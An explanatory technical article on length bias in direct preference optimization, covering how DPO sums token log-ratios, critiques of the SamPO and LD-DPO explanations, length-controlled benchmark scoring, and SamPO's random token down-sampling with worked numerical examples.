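# Token down-weighting and down-sampling against length bias in direct preference optimization

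## How DPO scores a response token by token

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen response that a person or another model preferred, and a rejected response. Training shifts the model's probabilities toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it spread quickly among developers of open models. DPO is also well known for making answers longer. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained with DPO wrote longer answers, on average, than either the chosen or the rejected responses in their training data.

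One suspected cause of length bias is that DPO scores a response by adding up one number for every token (the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step), so a longer response has more numbers in its sum. To counter this, token down-weighting multiplies some of the numbers by less than one, and down-sampling leaves some of them out.

### From preferences to a loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback works in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that assigns a number r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from the start of this stage. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

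The reward model learns from pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. These chances depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change them.

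DPO exploits that last property. For any reward function, the model that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form: it is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. With π for that model's probabilities and π₀ for the reference model's,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

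r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What survives of each reward, the β-scaled log-ratio, is the implicit reward, and the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the margin, Δ:

Δ = β log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ]

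The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(Δ), which shrinks as the margin Δ grows. Training minimizes the average loss over the dataset, with π now standing for the model being trained. DPO uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so every margin Δ is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to σ(−Δ). A pair that the model still ranks wrongly therefore produces a large update, while a pair with a large positive margin produces almost none. Anything that changes Δ also changes how much the model learns from that pair.

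### Splitting the score into tokens

A language model writes from left to right, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. For a response of n tokens,

log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ

where qₜ is the token log-ratio at position t: the log of the token's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. A log-ratio of 0.4 means that training has made the token about 1.5 times as likely in its context. Zero means no change, and −0.1 means that the token has lost about a tenth of its probability. The implicit reward is β times the sum.

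Several papers call this sum a "KL divergence", which can mislead. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the name for the log-ratio of a single response, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the log-ratio inside the reinforcement learning objective. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is an average of log-ratios over everything a model might write, and it can never be negative. Suppose the reference model gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The two log-ratios are 0.18 and −0.22. The divergence is their average weighted by the trained model's probabilities, which is 0.02. DPO adds up the log-ratios of the tokens in a given response without taking this average, so the total can be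 positive or negative.

The original derivation of DPO treats the response as one indivisible choice, which leaves open whether a single token's log-ratio means anything. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) rederived DPO with each token as a separate decision and arrived at the same loss. It also examined how a 2.8-billion-parameter model, trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts, scored two summaries of a post about a job offer: a correct one, and a copy that changed the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The scores of the wrong tokens stood out, and those of the other tokens hardly changed. This is encouraging for weighting tokens by importance, but it is a qualitative check on a handful of summaries, and the paper calls for larger studies.

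In the same derivation, a token's log-ratio times β equals, in the ideal case, the reward for that token plus the change in expected future reward. Over a whole response, these changes add up to zero except for a starting value that both responses share. This cancellation requires every token in both responses to count equally. A method that weights tokens unequally loses it and needs another justification, either a new derivation or experimental evidence.

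### Total weight and allocation

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, wrote down a general form that covers plain DPO and most of its token-weighting variants. Each token log-ratio gets a multiplier, its token weight w, before the sum:

Δ = β · ( Σᵢ w⁺ᵢ q⁺ᵢ − Σⱼ w⁻ⱼ q⁻ⱼ )

The first sum covers the tokens of the chosen response, and the second covers those of the rejected one. Plain DPO sets every weight to 1. Down-sampling sets some weights to 1 and the rest to 0, while down-weighting uses values between 0 and 1. Other schemes compute each token's weight from its position, meaning or estimated contribution to quality.

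Any such scheme sets both the total weight of each response, which is the sum of its token weights, and the allocation, which is how that total is divided among the tokens. In plain DPO, the total weight equals the response's length, so, as Li and colleagues point out, the gap between the totals of the chosen and rejected responses is their difference in length. The total and the allocation can vary independently. Dividing each token weight in plain DPO by the response's length brings both totals to 1 and keeps the allocation even, while moving weight from the last sentence to the first changes the allocation but not the total. When a method changes both at once, it is hard to tell which change improved the results.

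β complicates comparisons further. Halving every weight in both responses has exactly the same effect on the margin as halving β, so a scheme that lowers the total weights also weakens the signal unless somebody raises β to compensate. An experiment that compares two schemes at one fixed β may partly be comparing two effective values of β.

Some methods address length bias without weighting tokens. Park and colleagues' R-DPO leaves the token sum unchanged and adds an explicit length term to the margin. Others rebalance the training data so that the chosen response is less often the longer one.

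### A worked pair

An invented pair of very short responses makes these quantities concrete. The chosen response has six tokens and the rejected one has four, with these token log-ratios:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Rejected | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | | | 0.2 |

With β = 0.1, plain DPO gives the chosen response an implicit reward of 0.09 and the rejected response 0.02, a margin of 0.07. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chosen response then has a 51.7% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.659, slightly below its starting value. The total weights are 6 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one. The pair's shared length is four tokens, the length of the shorter response, and the excess tail is the fifth and sixth tokens of the chosen response.

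Dividing each response's token weights by its length gives the chosen response a score of 0.9 / 6 = 0.15 before β and the rejected one 0.2 / 4 = 0.05, so the margin drops to 0.01. Most of that drop comes from the change of scale just described, and a β of 0.7 would bring the margin back to 0.07. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) also divides by length, but its score omits the reference model and averages plain log-probabilities, with a β of 2.0 to 2.5.

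The allocation of weight among tokens can change the margin even when the length and total weight of each response stay the same. If the first chosen token gets a weight of 2 and the last a weight of 0, the totals remain 6 and 4, but the chosen sum rises from 0.9 to 1.2 and the margin from 0.07 to 0.10.

Real pairs run to hundreds of tokens, and the log-ratios are often negative for both the chosen and the rejected response. The reference model has usually already had supervised training on good responses. In that case, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues observed that the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both fell during DPO, and that those of rejected responses fell further.

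### The usual training data

Much of the research on DPO variants trains on UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built without human raters. For each of 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The answers average 305 tokens, against 95 in Anthropic's set of helpful dialogues and 37 in OpenAI's summarization data, so the two responses in a pair can differ far more in length.

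DPO needs pairs, so researchers reduce the four answers to two. Lu and colleagues trained on a version with about 61,000 pairs. Meng and colleagues popularized another method, which keeps only the instructions. The model about to be trained writes five new responses to each instruction, a separate scoring model ranks them, and the best and worst become the chosen and rejected responses. Results on one kind of data may not carry over to the other, because both responses in a regenerated pair come from the same model rather than from different models whose responses typically differ in length and style.

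### Tests, and how one of them corrects for length

Three tests recur in this literature, and all three use a language model as the judge. These judges tend to favor longer answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list, adding no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version higher 91% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time, but subtler padding may still mislead it.

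AlpacaEval 2 is the most important of the three here because it corrects for length. It has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, and it is easy to manipulate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate, 50% by construction, fell to 22.9% when the model was prompted to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible.

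Their correction asks what the win rate would have been had the answers been as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ · tanh( length difference / its standard deviation ) + instruction term

The model term captures how good the tested model is overall, and the instruction term captures how hard the instruction is. The middle term captures length, with φ fitted separately for each model. Its tanh function flattens out, so each extra stretch of text counts for less. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities over all the instructions, with the middle term set to zero. With this correction, the concise and verbose versions of the baseline model score 41.9% and 51.6%. Across models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between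 anonymous answers, rises from 0.94 to 0.98.

The adjustment can be large enough to erase a wide gap between two models. An older GPT-4 with short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, while a Mistral model tuned with DPO, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

The length-controlled win rate still depends somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's rate moved between 23% and 29% as the requested length changed. Some of that change may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. Some may come from the regression, which estimates the effect of length from instructions where a model wrote more or less than usual. If a model's answers are longer than the baseline's by a similar amount everywhere, there is little variation to estimate from. Either way, a lead of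 two or three points between methods whose answers differ in length is weak evidence that one is better.

MT-Bench, introduced by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, math and coding. DPO researchers usually have the judge grade each answer on its own from 1 to 10. These scores are too coarse for close comparisons. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and with SimPO, both models scored 7.0, though their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 40.3% for DPO and 44.7% for SimPO.

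Arena-Hard separates models better. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built it by filtering 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts down to 500 demanding ones, mostly technical. The judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer twice, swapping the order the second time. The standard win rate has no length correction. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO, another DPO variant, narrowly beat SimPO on Arena-Hard (22.6% to 21.0%) but trailed it on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (23.8% to 32.1%). CPO's answers were about 50% longer on average. A method that shortens answers can thus lose ground on Arena-Hard without getting worse, so the average answer length is worth checking alongside any win rate.

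## How a difference in length enters the training signal

A model trained with DPO can become wordy for two reasons. People and judge models tend to prefer longer answers, so the chosen response is more often the longer one, and the model may learn from this data to write more. The loss may also favor length, because it sums over more terms when a response is longer. Lu and colleagues, who proposed a down-sampling method called SamPO, argue that the loss contributes to the problem as well as the data.

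Biased data can make a model wordy even if the loss does not favor length. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also makes models verbose, although its reward model gives each response a single score rather than a sum over tokens. Park and colleagues found that DPO models write more than even the chosen responses, but biased data could explain this too. A model that learns from thousands of pairs that longer responses are preferred could extrapolate beyond the longest response in its training data.

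The two causes are hard to separate because both operate only when the responses in a pair differ in length. One way to separate them is to work out from the gradient how the loss handles a length difference. Another is to change the token weights while holding the data fixed.

### The gradient of the loss

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, −log σ(Δ). The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is −σ(−Δ). The reference model is frozen, so its terms in Δ drop out of the derivative, which leaves

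∇L = −β σ(−Δ) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the same formula. A training step moves the parameters against the gradient, so it adds a multiple of the bracketed term to them. The factor β σ(−Δ) sets the strength of the update and is the same for both responses in the pair.

Each log-probability in the bracket is a sum over tokens, and so is its gradient:

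∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ log π(token 1) + ∇ log π(token 2) + … + ∇ log π(token n)

A chosen response of 300 tokens contributes 300 token gradients to the bracket, while a rejected response of 100 tokens contributes 100. Length can therefore affect a pair's update both through Δ, which changes the update's strength, and through the number of token gradients.

Only the number of token gradients matters at the first step, when every Δ is still zero and σ(−Δ) is 0.5 whatever the lengths.

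The effect of a response's length on its gradient depends on how closely its token gradients align. If they all had the same direction and size, 400 tokens would produce a gradient four times as large as 100 tokens would. If their directions were unrelated, much of the gradient would cancel and the ratio would be about two, the square root of four. Optimizers further weaken the link between length and the size of the update. AdamW, which Lu and colleagues used, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a pair's share of the batch gradient matters more than the absolute size of its gradient.

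Gradients from different tokens probably align to some degree in their effect on stopping. At every position the model gives some probability to a special token that ends the response. By the formula for token probabilities, raising the probability of the token that came next lowers the scores of all the alternatives, each in proportion to its current probability. Every ordinary token in a chosen response therefore makes stopping at that position less likely, and every ordinary token in a rejected response makes it more likely. The effect is close to zero in the middle of a phrase but considerable at the end of a paragraph, where the model might give stopping a 20% chance. A longer response has more such points, so it discourages stopping more if it was chosen and encourages it more if it was rejected. On this account, the sum over tokens amplifies whatever length preference the data contain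 and does not favor longer or shorter responses by itself.

### SamPO's explanation: overestimated rewards

Lu and colleagues instead argue that when the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, its extra tokens inflate the margin Δ. In their account, this "overestimated reward" contributes more to the gradient, so long chosen responses dominate training. When the chosen response is shorter, they argue, the reward is underestimated and the model learns less from the pair.

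The factor σ(−Δ) in the gradient falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.27 at 1 and 0.05 at 3, so the model learns less from a pair when its margin is inflated. The current version of the SamPO paper has this factor in the right place and credits Shiyue Xu with correcting an error in the gradient equation of an earlier draft, but the text still describes overestimated rewards as the ones that contribute more. Apart from that correction, the explanation seems to have drawn no published challenge, and the rest of this test is reasoning from the formulas.

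It isn't even certain that a longer chosen response has the larger margin. Let a be the average token log-ratio in the chosen response and b the average in the rejected one, with n⁺ and n⁻ tokens respectively:

Δ = β ( n⁺ a − n⁻ b )

Now compare a pair whose chosen response has 300 tokens and whose rejected response has 100 with a pair in which these lengths are swapped. If a and b are the same in both pairs, the margins differ by 200 β (a + b). The pair with the longer chosen response has the larger margin only if a + b is positive. With β = 0.1, three invented cases look like this:

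| Average log-ratio (chosen, rejected) | Δ if chosen is longer | σ(−Δ) | Δ if chosen is shorter | σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.02, −0.02 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| −0.01, −0.04 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 1.1 | 0.25 |

In the top row, which matches Lu and colleagues' description of the rewards, the pair with the longer chosen response gets only about half the update strength of the other pair. In the middle row, chosen tokens have gained as much probability as rejected tokens have lost, so it makes no difference which response is longer. In the bottom row, both kinds of token have lost probability, the rejected ones more. Extra chosen tokens therefore lower the margin, and the pair with the longer chosen response gets the stronger update because that response's reward is too low.

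The case in the bottom row is common in DPO training. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked a small model, GPT-2 Medium, on 100 pairs of human preference data. Between the first epoch and the thousandth, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses from −258.9 to −436.9. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far more than anyone would use in practice, but both averages had already fallen by epoch 100. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also observed that both could fall, in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

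It may seem odd that training can lower the probability of the response it is supposed to promote. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) derives the reason from the chain rule. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. In a small step on one pair, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to

‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

The first term is how much raising the chosen response's probability contributes to the update. The second is how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's, and it is large when the two responses are similar. The chosen response loses probability when the second term exceeds the first, which can happen only if g⁻ is larger than g⁺. More tokens usually mean a larger gradient, so a long rejected response makes this more likely. In a real run, steps on other pairs also change the chosen response's probability, so the condition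 describes only a tendency.

The table also simplifies by assuming equal averages. Log-ratios may be smaller late in a response than at its start, in which case the excess tail adds less to the margin than it would if the averages were equal.

Only the part of SamPO's explanation about the number of summed gradients still holds. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) attributes this narrower explanation, that long responses receive more gradient updates than concise ones, to earlier work. It does not require an overestimated reward, and it holds from the first training step. However, it applies equally to long rejected responses, so it leads to longer answers only if the data favor them or if lowering the probability of a long response affects length less than raising it does.

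The size of the margin tends to grow with length, though its sign can go either way. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, gives this as the reason for replacing the sum over tokens with a mean, and it raises β to 5 to compensate. This matches a plain sum with β = 0.1 for a 50-token response, while each token in a 500-token response counts a tenth as much. Dividing by length changes both the strength and the token gradients, so if the method works, the result can't show which of them caused the problem.

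### LD-DPO's explanation: unequal derivatives

A second theoretical account comes from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced LD-DPO, a method that reduces the weight of the longer response's excess tail. They treat the loss as a function of two quantities, the probabilities of the two complete responses, and take the derivative with respect to each. In size, these are

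|∂L / ∂π(y⁺)| = β σ(−Δ) / π(y⁺)  and  |∂L / ∂π(y⁻)| = β σ(−Δ) / π(y⁻)

Dividing the first by the second gives π(y⁻) / π(y⁺). Liu and colleagues point out that the probability of a whole response is a product of numbers below 1, so it falls quickly with length. If the chosen response is longer, it usually has the smaller probability and the larger derivative. They conclude that DPO concentrates on raising the probability of the chosen response in that case. If the rejected response is longer, DPO concentrates on suppressing it, which does little to teach the model the short chosen one. In their account, this asymmetry makes the model wordy.

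The size of the ratio is a reason to doubt that it governs training. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.5, with 300 tokens in the chosen response and 100 in the rejected one. The ratio is then 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. If it governed training, the rejected response in such a pair would have practically no influence.

It doesn't govern training, because an optimizer can't adjust the probability of a response directly. It adjusts the parameters, and the chain rule says how far each probability moves as a result:

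∇L = ∂L/∂π(y⁺) · ∇π(y⁺) + ∂L/∂π(y⁻) · ∇π(y⁻)

The gradient of any probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, ∇π = π ∇ log π. Each derivative contains a factor 1/π, and each ∇π contains a factor π. These factors cancel, leaving the gradient derived earlier, with the same strength β σ(−Δ) on both responses.

For example, suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.1, so that LD-DPO's ratio is 100. A parameter change that raises both log-probabilities by 0.01 raises the chosen response's probability by about 0.00001 and the rejected one's by about 0.001. The loss is 100 times as sensitive to the chosen response's probability, but that probability changes by only one hundredth as much, so the two effects on the loss cancel.

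The asymmetry between the two derivatives depends on the choice of variables. In an earlier paper, *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) did the same calculation with each response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Both ratios start at 1, so the derivatives are equal in size at the first step, whatever the lengths of the responses. As training separates the responses, the derivative for the rejected one becomes larger, and Feng and colleagues concluded that DPO is better at teaching a model what to avoid than what to write. Liu and colleagues used the raw probabilities and found that the chosen response gets the larger derivative whenever it is the less likely of the two. With log-probabilities, the derivatives are always equal in size. All three calculations describe the same loss and parameter updates,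 so an asymmetry that depends on the choice of variables can't be what makes models wordy.

The 1/π factor recurs in this literature. *InfoPO* (2025) attributes the falling probability of chosen responses to a rejected-response gradient that becomes extremely large as π(y⁻) approaches zero. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that the derivatives differ in size even with respect to the log-probabilities, but those derivatives are the same size.

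Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, come closest to a published correction of LD-DPO's argument about length, though they didn't intend one. They call the ratio of derivatives an imbalance and blame it for several weaknesses of DPO. Yet they prove in their first theorem that a DPO update changes the two responses' scores by equal amounts in opposite directions. The theorem assumes that the gradients of all responses are about the same size, which removes the only way length affects the first update. No published comment appears to apply the cancellation to LD-DPO's argument, so that objection rests on the derivation alone.

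Liu and colleagues also measured log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) on UltraFeedback pairs. It was typically below zero when the chosen response was longer and above zero when the rejected response was longer. Counting only tokens within the shared length raised the average difference for Llama2-13B-Chat by 19.66 in the first group and lowered it by 14.01 in the second. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the average rose by 18.37 and fell by 13.68, respectively. Liu and colleagues interpret the difference in log-probability as reflecting the implicit reward. But the implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so at the start of training Δ is zero even if the raw log-probabilities differ by 20.

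Ignoring the reference model can just as easily lead to the opposite prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also starts from the fact that longer responses have lower log-probabilities, but warns that a much longer chosen response can bias the loss toward shorter answers.

LD-DPO could still curb wordiness for reasons other than the one its paper gives. Giving the excess tail less weight reduces both the tail's contribution to the margin and the gradients on its tokens.

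### Splitting the data by length

Lu and colleagues also tested their explanation by experiment. From UltraFeedback they selected two subsets of about 27,000 pairs each by length alone, one in which the chosen response was always longer than the rejected one and one in which it was always shorter. They then trained Tulu2-13B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, on each subset and on the full dataset. They trained on each dataset once with DPO and once with SamPO, which draws the same number of tokens at random from both responses.

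The five tests have definite right answers: GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words), PiQA (everyday physics), MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The top row of the table shows the model's scores before preference training.

| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | PiQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
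| None | 40.56 | 37.17 | 81.39 | 55.53 | 33.78 | 49.69 |
| DPO, chosen longer | 41.24 | 37.89 | 81.28 | 55.86 | 38.68 | 50.99 |
| DPO, chosen shorter | 34.50 | 6.00 | 77.09 | 54.87 | 30.48 | 40.59 |
| DPO, all data | 42.61 | 43.76 | 81.77 | 55.85 | 35.86 | 51.97 |
| SamPO, chosen longer | 42.61 | 38.01 | 81.18 | 55.86 | 36.11 | 50.75 |
| SamPO, chosen shorter | 41.70 | 33.93 | 81.18 | 55.50 | 36.35 | 49.73 |
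| SamPO, all data | 42.68 | 44.12 | 81.28 | 55.80 | 40.15 | 52.81 |

When the chosen response was always shorter, DPO lowered the model's average score to 9.1 points below that of the untrained model. About two thirds of the drop came from IFEval. Learning to be brief would explain failures on instructions to write at length, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model also got worse at arithmetic and everyday physics. A model trained with SamPO on the same pairs scored almost the same as the untrained model.

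That comparison is the most informative because the data are the same and only the treatment of tokens differs. It is good evidence that plain DPO can do serious damage when rejected responses are consistently longer, and that the pairs themselves do not cause all of the damage. The other comparisons show much less. With longer chosen responses, where rewards should be overestimated, DPO did slightly better than SamPO. On all the data, SamPO led by 0.84 points, all of it from TruthfulQA. In the paper's main comparison, which uses the same model and dataset, DPO averages 52.80 and SamPO 52.99. DPO's average therefore differs by 0.83 points between the two sets of results, about as much as SamPO's lead on all the data.

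The collapse also fits poorly with Lu and colleagues' explanation that DPO underestimates the rewards of short chosen responses and so learns less from them. A model that had learned little should have stayed near 49.69, but this one got much worse.

The number of token gradients offers a better explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. When the rejected response is always longer, most of the token gradients in every pair push probabilities down, and the chosen response is more likely to lose probability too. The loss rewards only a growing gap between the two, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* points out, and doesn't control where the lost probability goes. Some of it may go to poor text that appears in neither response. SamPO drops the surplus rejected tokens, which removes much of the downward push. This also lowers the rejected response's total weight, so plain DPO with a lower β or learning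 rate might have avoided some of the damage too, but the experiment didn't include that control.

Comparing one subset with another is even riskier, because selecting by length also selects by content, although Lu and colleagues describe the subsets as coming from the same distribution and differing only in length. The cases where GPT-4 preferred the shorter answer may include more questions that call for brevity, or more long answers with serious errors. The quality gap between the two responses may also differ across subsets. The full dataset has more than twice as many pairs as either subset, so its better results may partly reflect the amount of training.

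The results for the six trained models cover only accuracies and reward curves, not the length of the models' answers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that unequal lengths can disrupt DPO, but it doesn't show whether DPO's sum over tokens makes a model wordier than the data alone would.

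## Random down-sampling to equal lengths: SamPO

SamPO counts the same number of tokens in each response of a pair, so both responses get the same total weight. It randomly picks which tokens of the longer response to count, so on average those tokens get equal weight. Because the tokens are selected without regard to importance, SamPO is a fairly direct test of whether equal totals are enough to curb length bias.

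### The algorithm

Lu and colleagues changed one part of DPO, the sum over tokens. For each training pair, SamPO does the following:

1. Run the trained model and the reference model on both complete responses, and compute every token log-ratio.
2. Set T_m to the shared length, which is the length of the shorter response.
3. Draw T_m tokens uniformly at random from each response.
4. Add up the log-ratios of the drawn tokens, multiply the difference between the two sums by β to get the margin Δ, and apply the usual loss, −log σ(Δ).

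The tokens left out of the sum still serve as context. The log-ratio of the 250th token, for example, depends on all 249 tokens before it, whether or not they count toward the score. Because the model still processes the full text, SamPO saves no computation. Lu and colleagues report that the down-sampling step lengthens training only slightly.

The SamPO formula does not specify whether the same token can be drawn twice. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, wrote their own implementation and drew tokens without replacement, so every token of the shorter response counts exactly once. This is the natural reading of "down-sampling". Drawing with replacement would give the same sums on average but would add noise even to pairs of equal length. Yamamoto and Kawahara drew new positions at every training step and used the same positions for the trained and reference models.

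Drawing a new random sample on each pass also means that most tokens are used at some point. If one response is twice as long as the other, each draw leaves out half of the longer response's tokens, but about 88% of that response's tokens are used at least once in three passes over the data.

### The average effect

In the invented pair from the first section, the chosen response has six tokens with log-ratios of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the rejected response has four tokens whose log-ratios sum to 0.2. SamPO counts all four rejected tokens and four of the six from the chosen response, drawn at random. Over the 15 possible draws, the chosen sum has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of about 0.16. It is lowest, at 0.30, when the 0.4 and the 0.2 are left out, and highest, at 0.80, when the 0 and one of the 0.1s are left out. With β = 0.1, the margin averages 0.04, compared with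 0.07 in plain DPO, and ranges from 0.01 to 0.06 depending on the draw.

The mean follows from the fact that each chosen token has a 4/6 chance of counting, and 4/6 of 0.9 is 0.60. If the longer response has T tokens, each one counts with probability T_m / T, so

expected sum = (T_m / T) · (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T)

In expectation, SamPO gives the same margin as plain DPO with a weight of T_m / T on every token of the longer response and 1 on every token of the shorter one. This expected margin is β T_m (a − b), where a and b are again the average log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so it doesn't depend on which response is longer. The three invented cases in the previous section had responses of 300 and 100 tokens. In two of them, swapping the lengths changed plain DPO's margin from 1.1 to 0.1 or the reverse. SamPO's expected margins for the three cases are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, whichever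 response is longer. SamPO also equalizes the number of token gradients, with 100 from each response.

SamPO can't remove a preference in the data for longer or shorter responses. The special token that ends the shorter response always counts, so if that response was rejected, the model learns not to stop there. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained a model to recall facts from stories, using pairs in which the rejected response was longer at least 98% of the time. With SamPO, the model's average answer shrank from 28 words to two.

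### The noise that sampling adds

Each training step uses a single random draw, not the average over all draws. If s² is the variance of the token log-ratios within the longer response, the margin has a variance of

Var(Δ) = β² · T_m · s² · (T − T_m) / (T − 1)

There is no sampling noise when the two responses have equal lengths. In the worked pair, the margin has a standard deviation of only 0.016, but real responses can be noisier. With responses of 400 and 200 tokens, a β of 0.1, and log-ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin has a standard deviation of 0.5. A pair with an average margin of 1 could easily have a margin of 0.5 on one draw and 1.5 on another, which would give update strengths σ(−Δ) of 0.38 and 0.18.

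At the first training step, when σ(−Δ) is 0.5 for any draw, this noise averages out exactly, and the average gradient is the one that the fixed weights T_m / T would give. Later the noise no longer averages out, because the loss is curved: a draw that lowers the margin raises the loss by more than an equally lucky draw reduces it. If Δ̄ is the average margin, the average loss is approximately

−log σ(Δ̄) + ½ · σ(Δ̄) · σ(−Δ̄) · Var(Δ)

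In the example with 400 and 200 tokens, the second term adds about 0.025 to a loss of 0.313. Training minimizes their sum, which slightly favors more even log-ratios within the longer response. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, regularizes models in a similar way. This effect may reduce overfitting, but it also mildly discourages the model from concentrating its changes on a few decisive tokens, the behavior that methods that weight tokens by importance are meant to encourage.

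### Averaging instead of sampling

Dividing each sum by the length of its response also equalizes the totals, and it needs no random draws. SimPO, the best-known method of this kind, puts the following margin into the usual loss:

Δ = (β / n⁺) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β / n⁻) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ

Here n⁺ and n⁻ are the two lengths, and γ is a fixed target margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. A pair of 400-token responses has the same total weight as a pair of 100-token responses, whereas in DPO and SamPO the longer pair has four times as much.

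Lu and colleagues also tried their own averaging method, DPO-SANorm. It keeps the reference model, divides each response's sum by that response's length, and multiplies both results by the average length of the two responses, which keeps the scores on roughly the same scale as in DPO. The table below compares the schemes on the worked pair, with β = 0.1 throughout. The plain average in the second row uses log-ratios, unlike SimPO.

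| Scheme | Weight per chosen token | Weight per rejected token | Total weights | Margin Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 6 and 4 | 0.07 |
| Plain average | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1 and 1 | 0.01 |
| DPO-SANorm | 0.83 | 1.25 | 5 and 5 | 0.05 |
| SamPO, on average | 0.67 | 1 | 4 and 4 | 0.04 |

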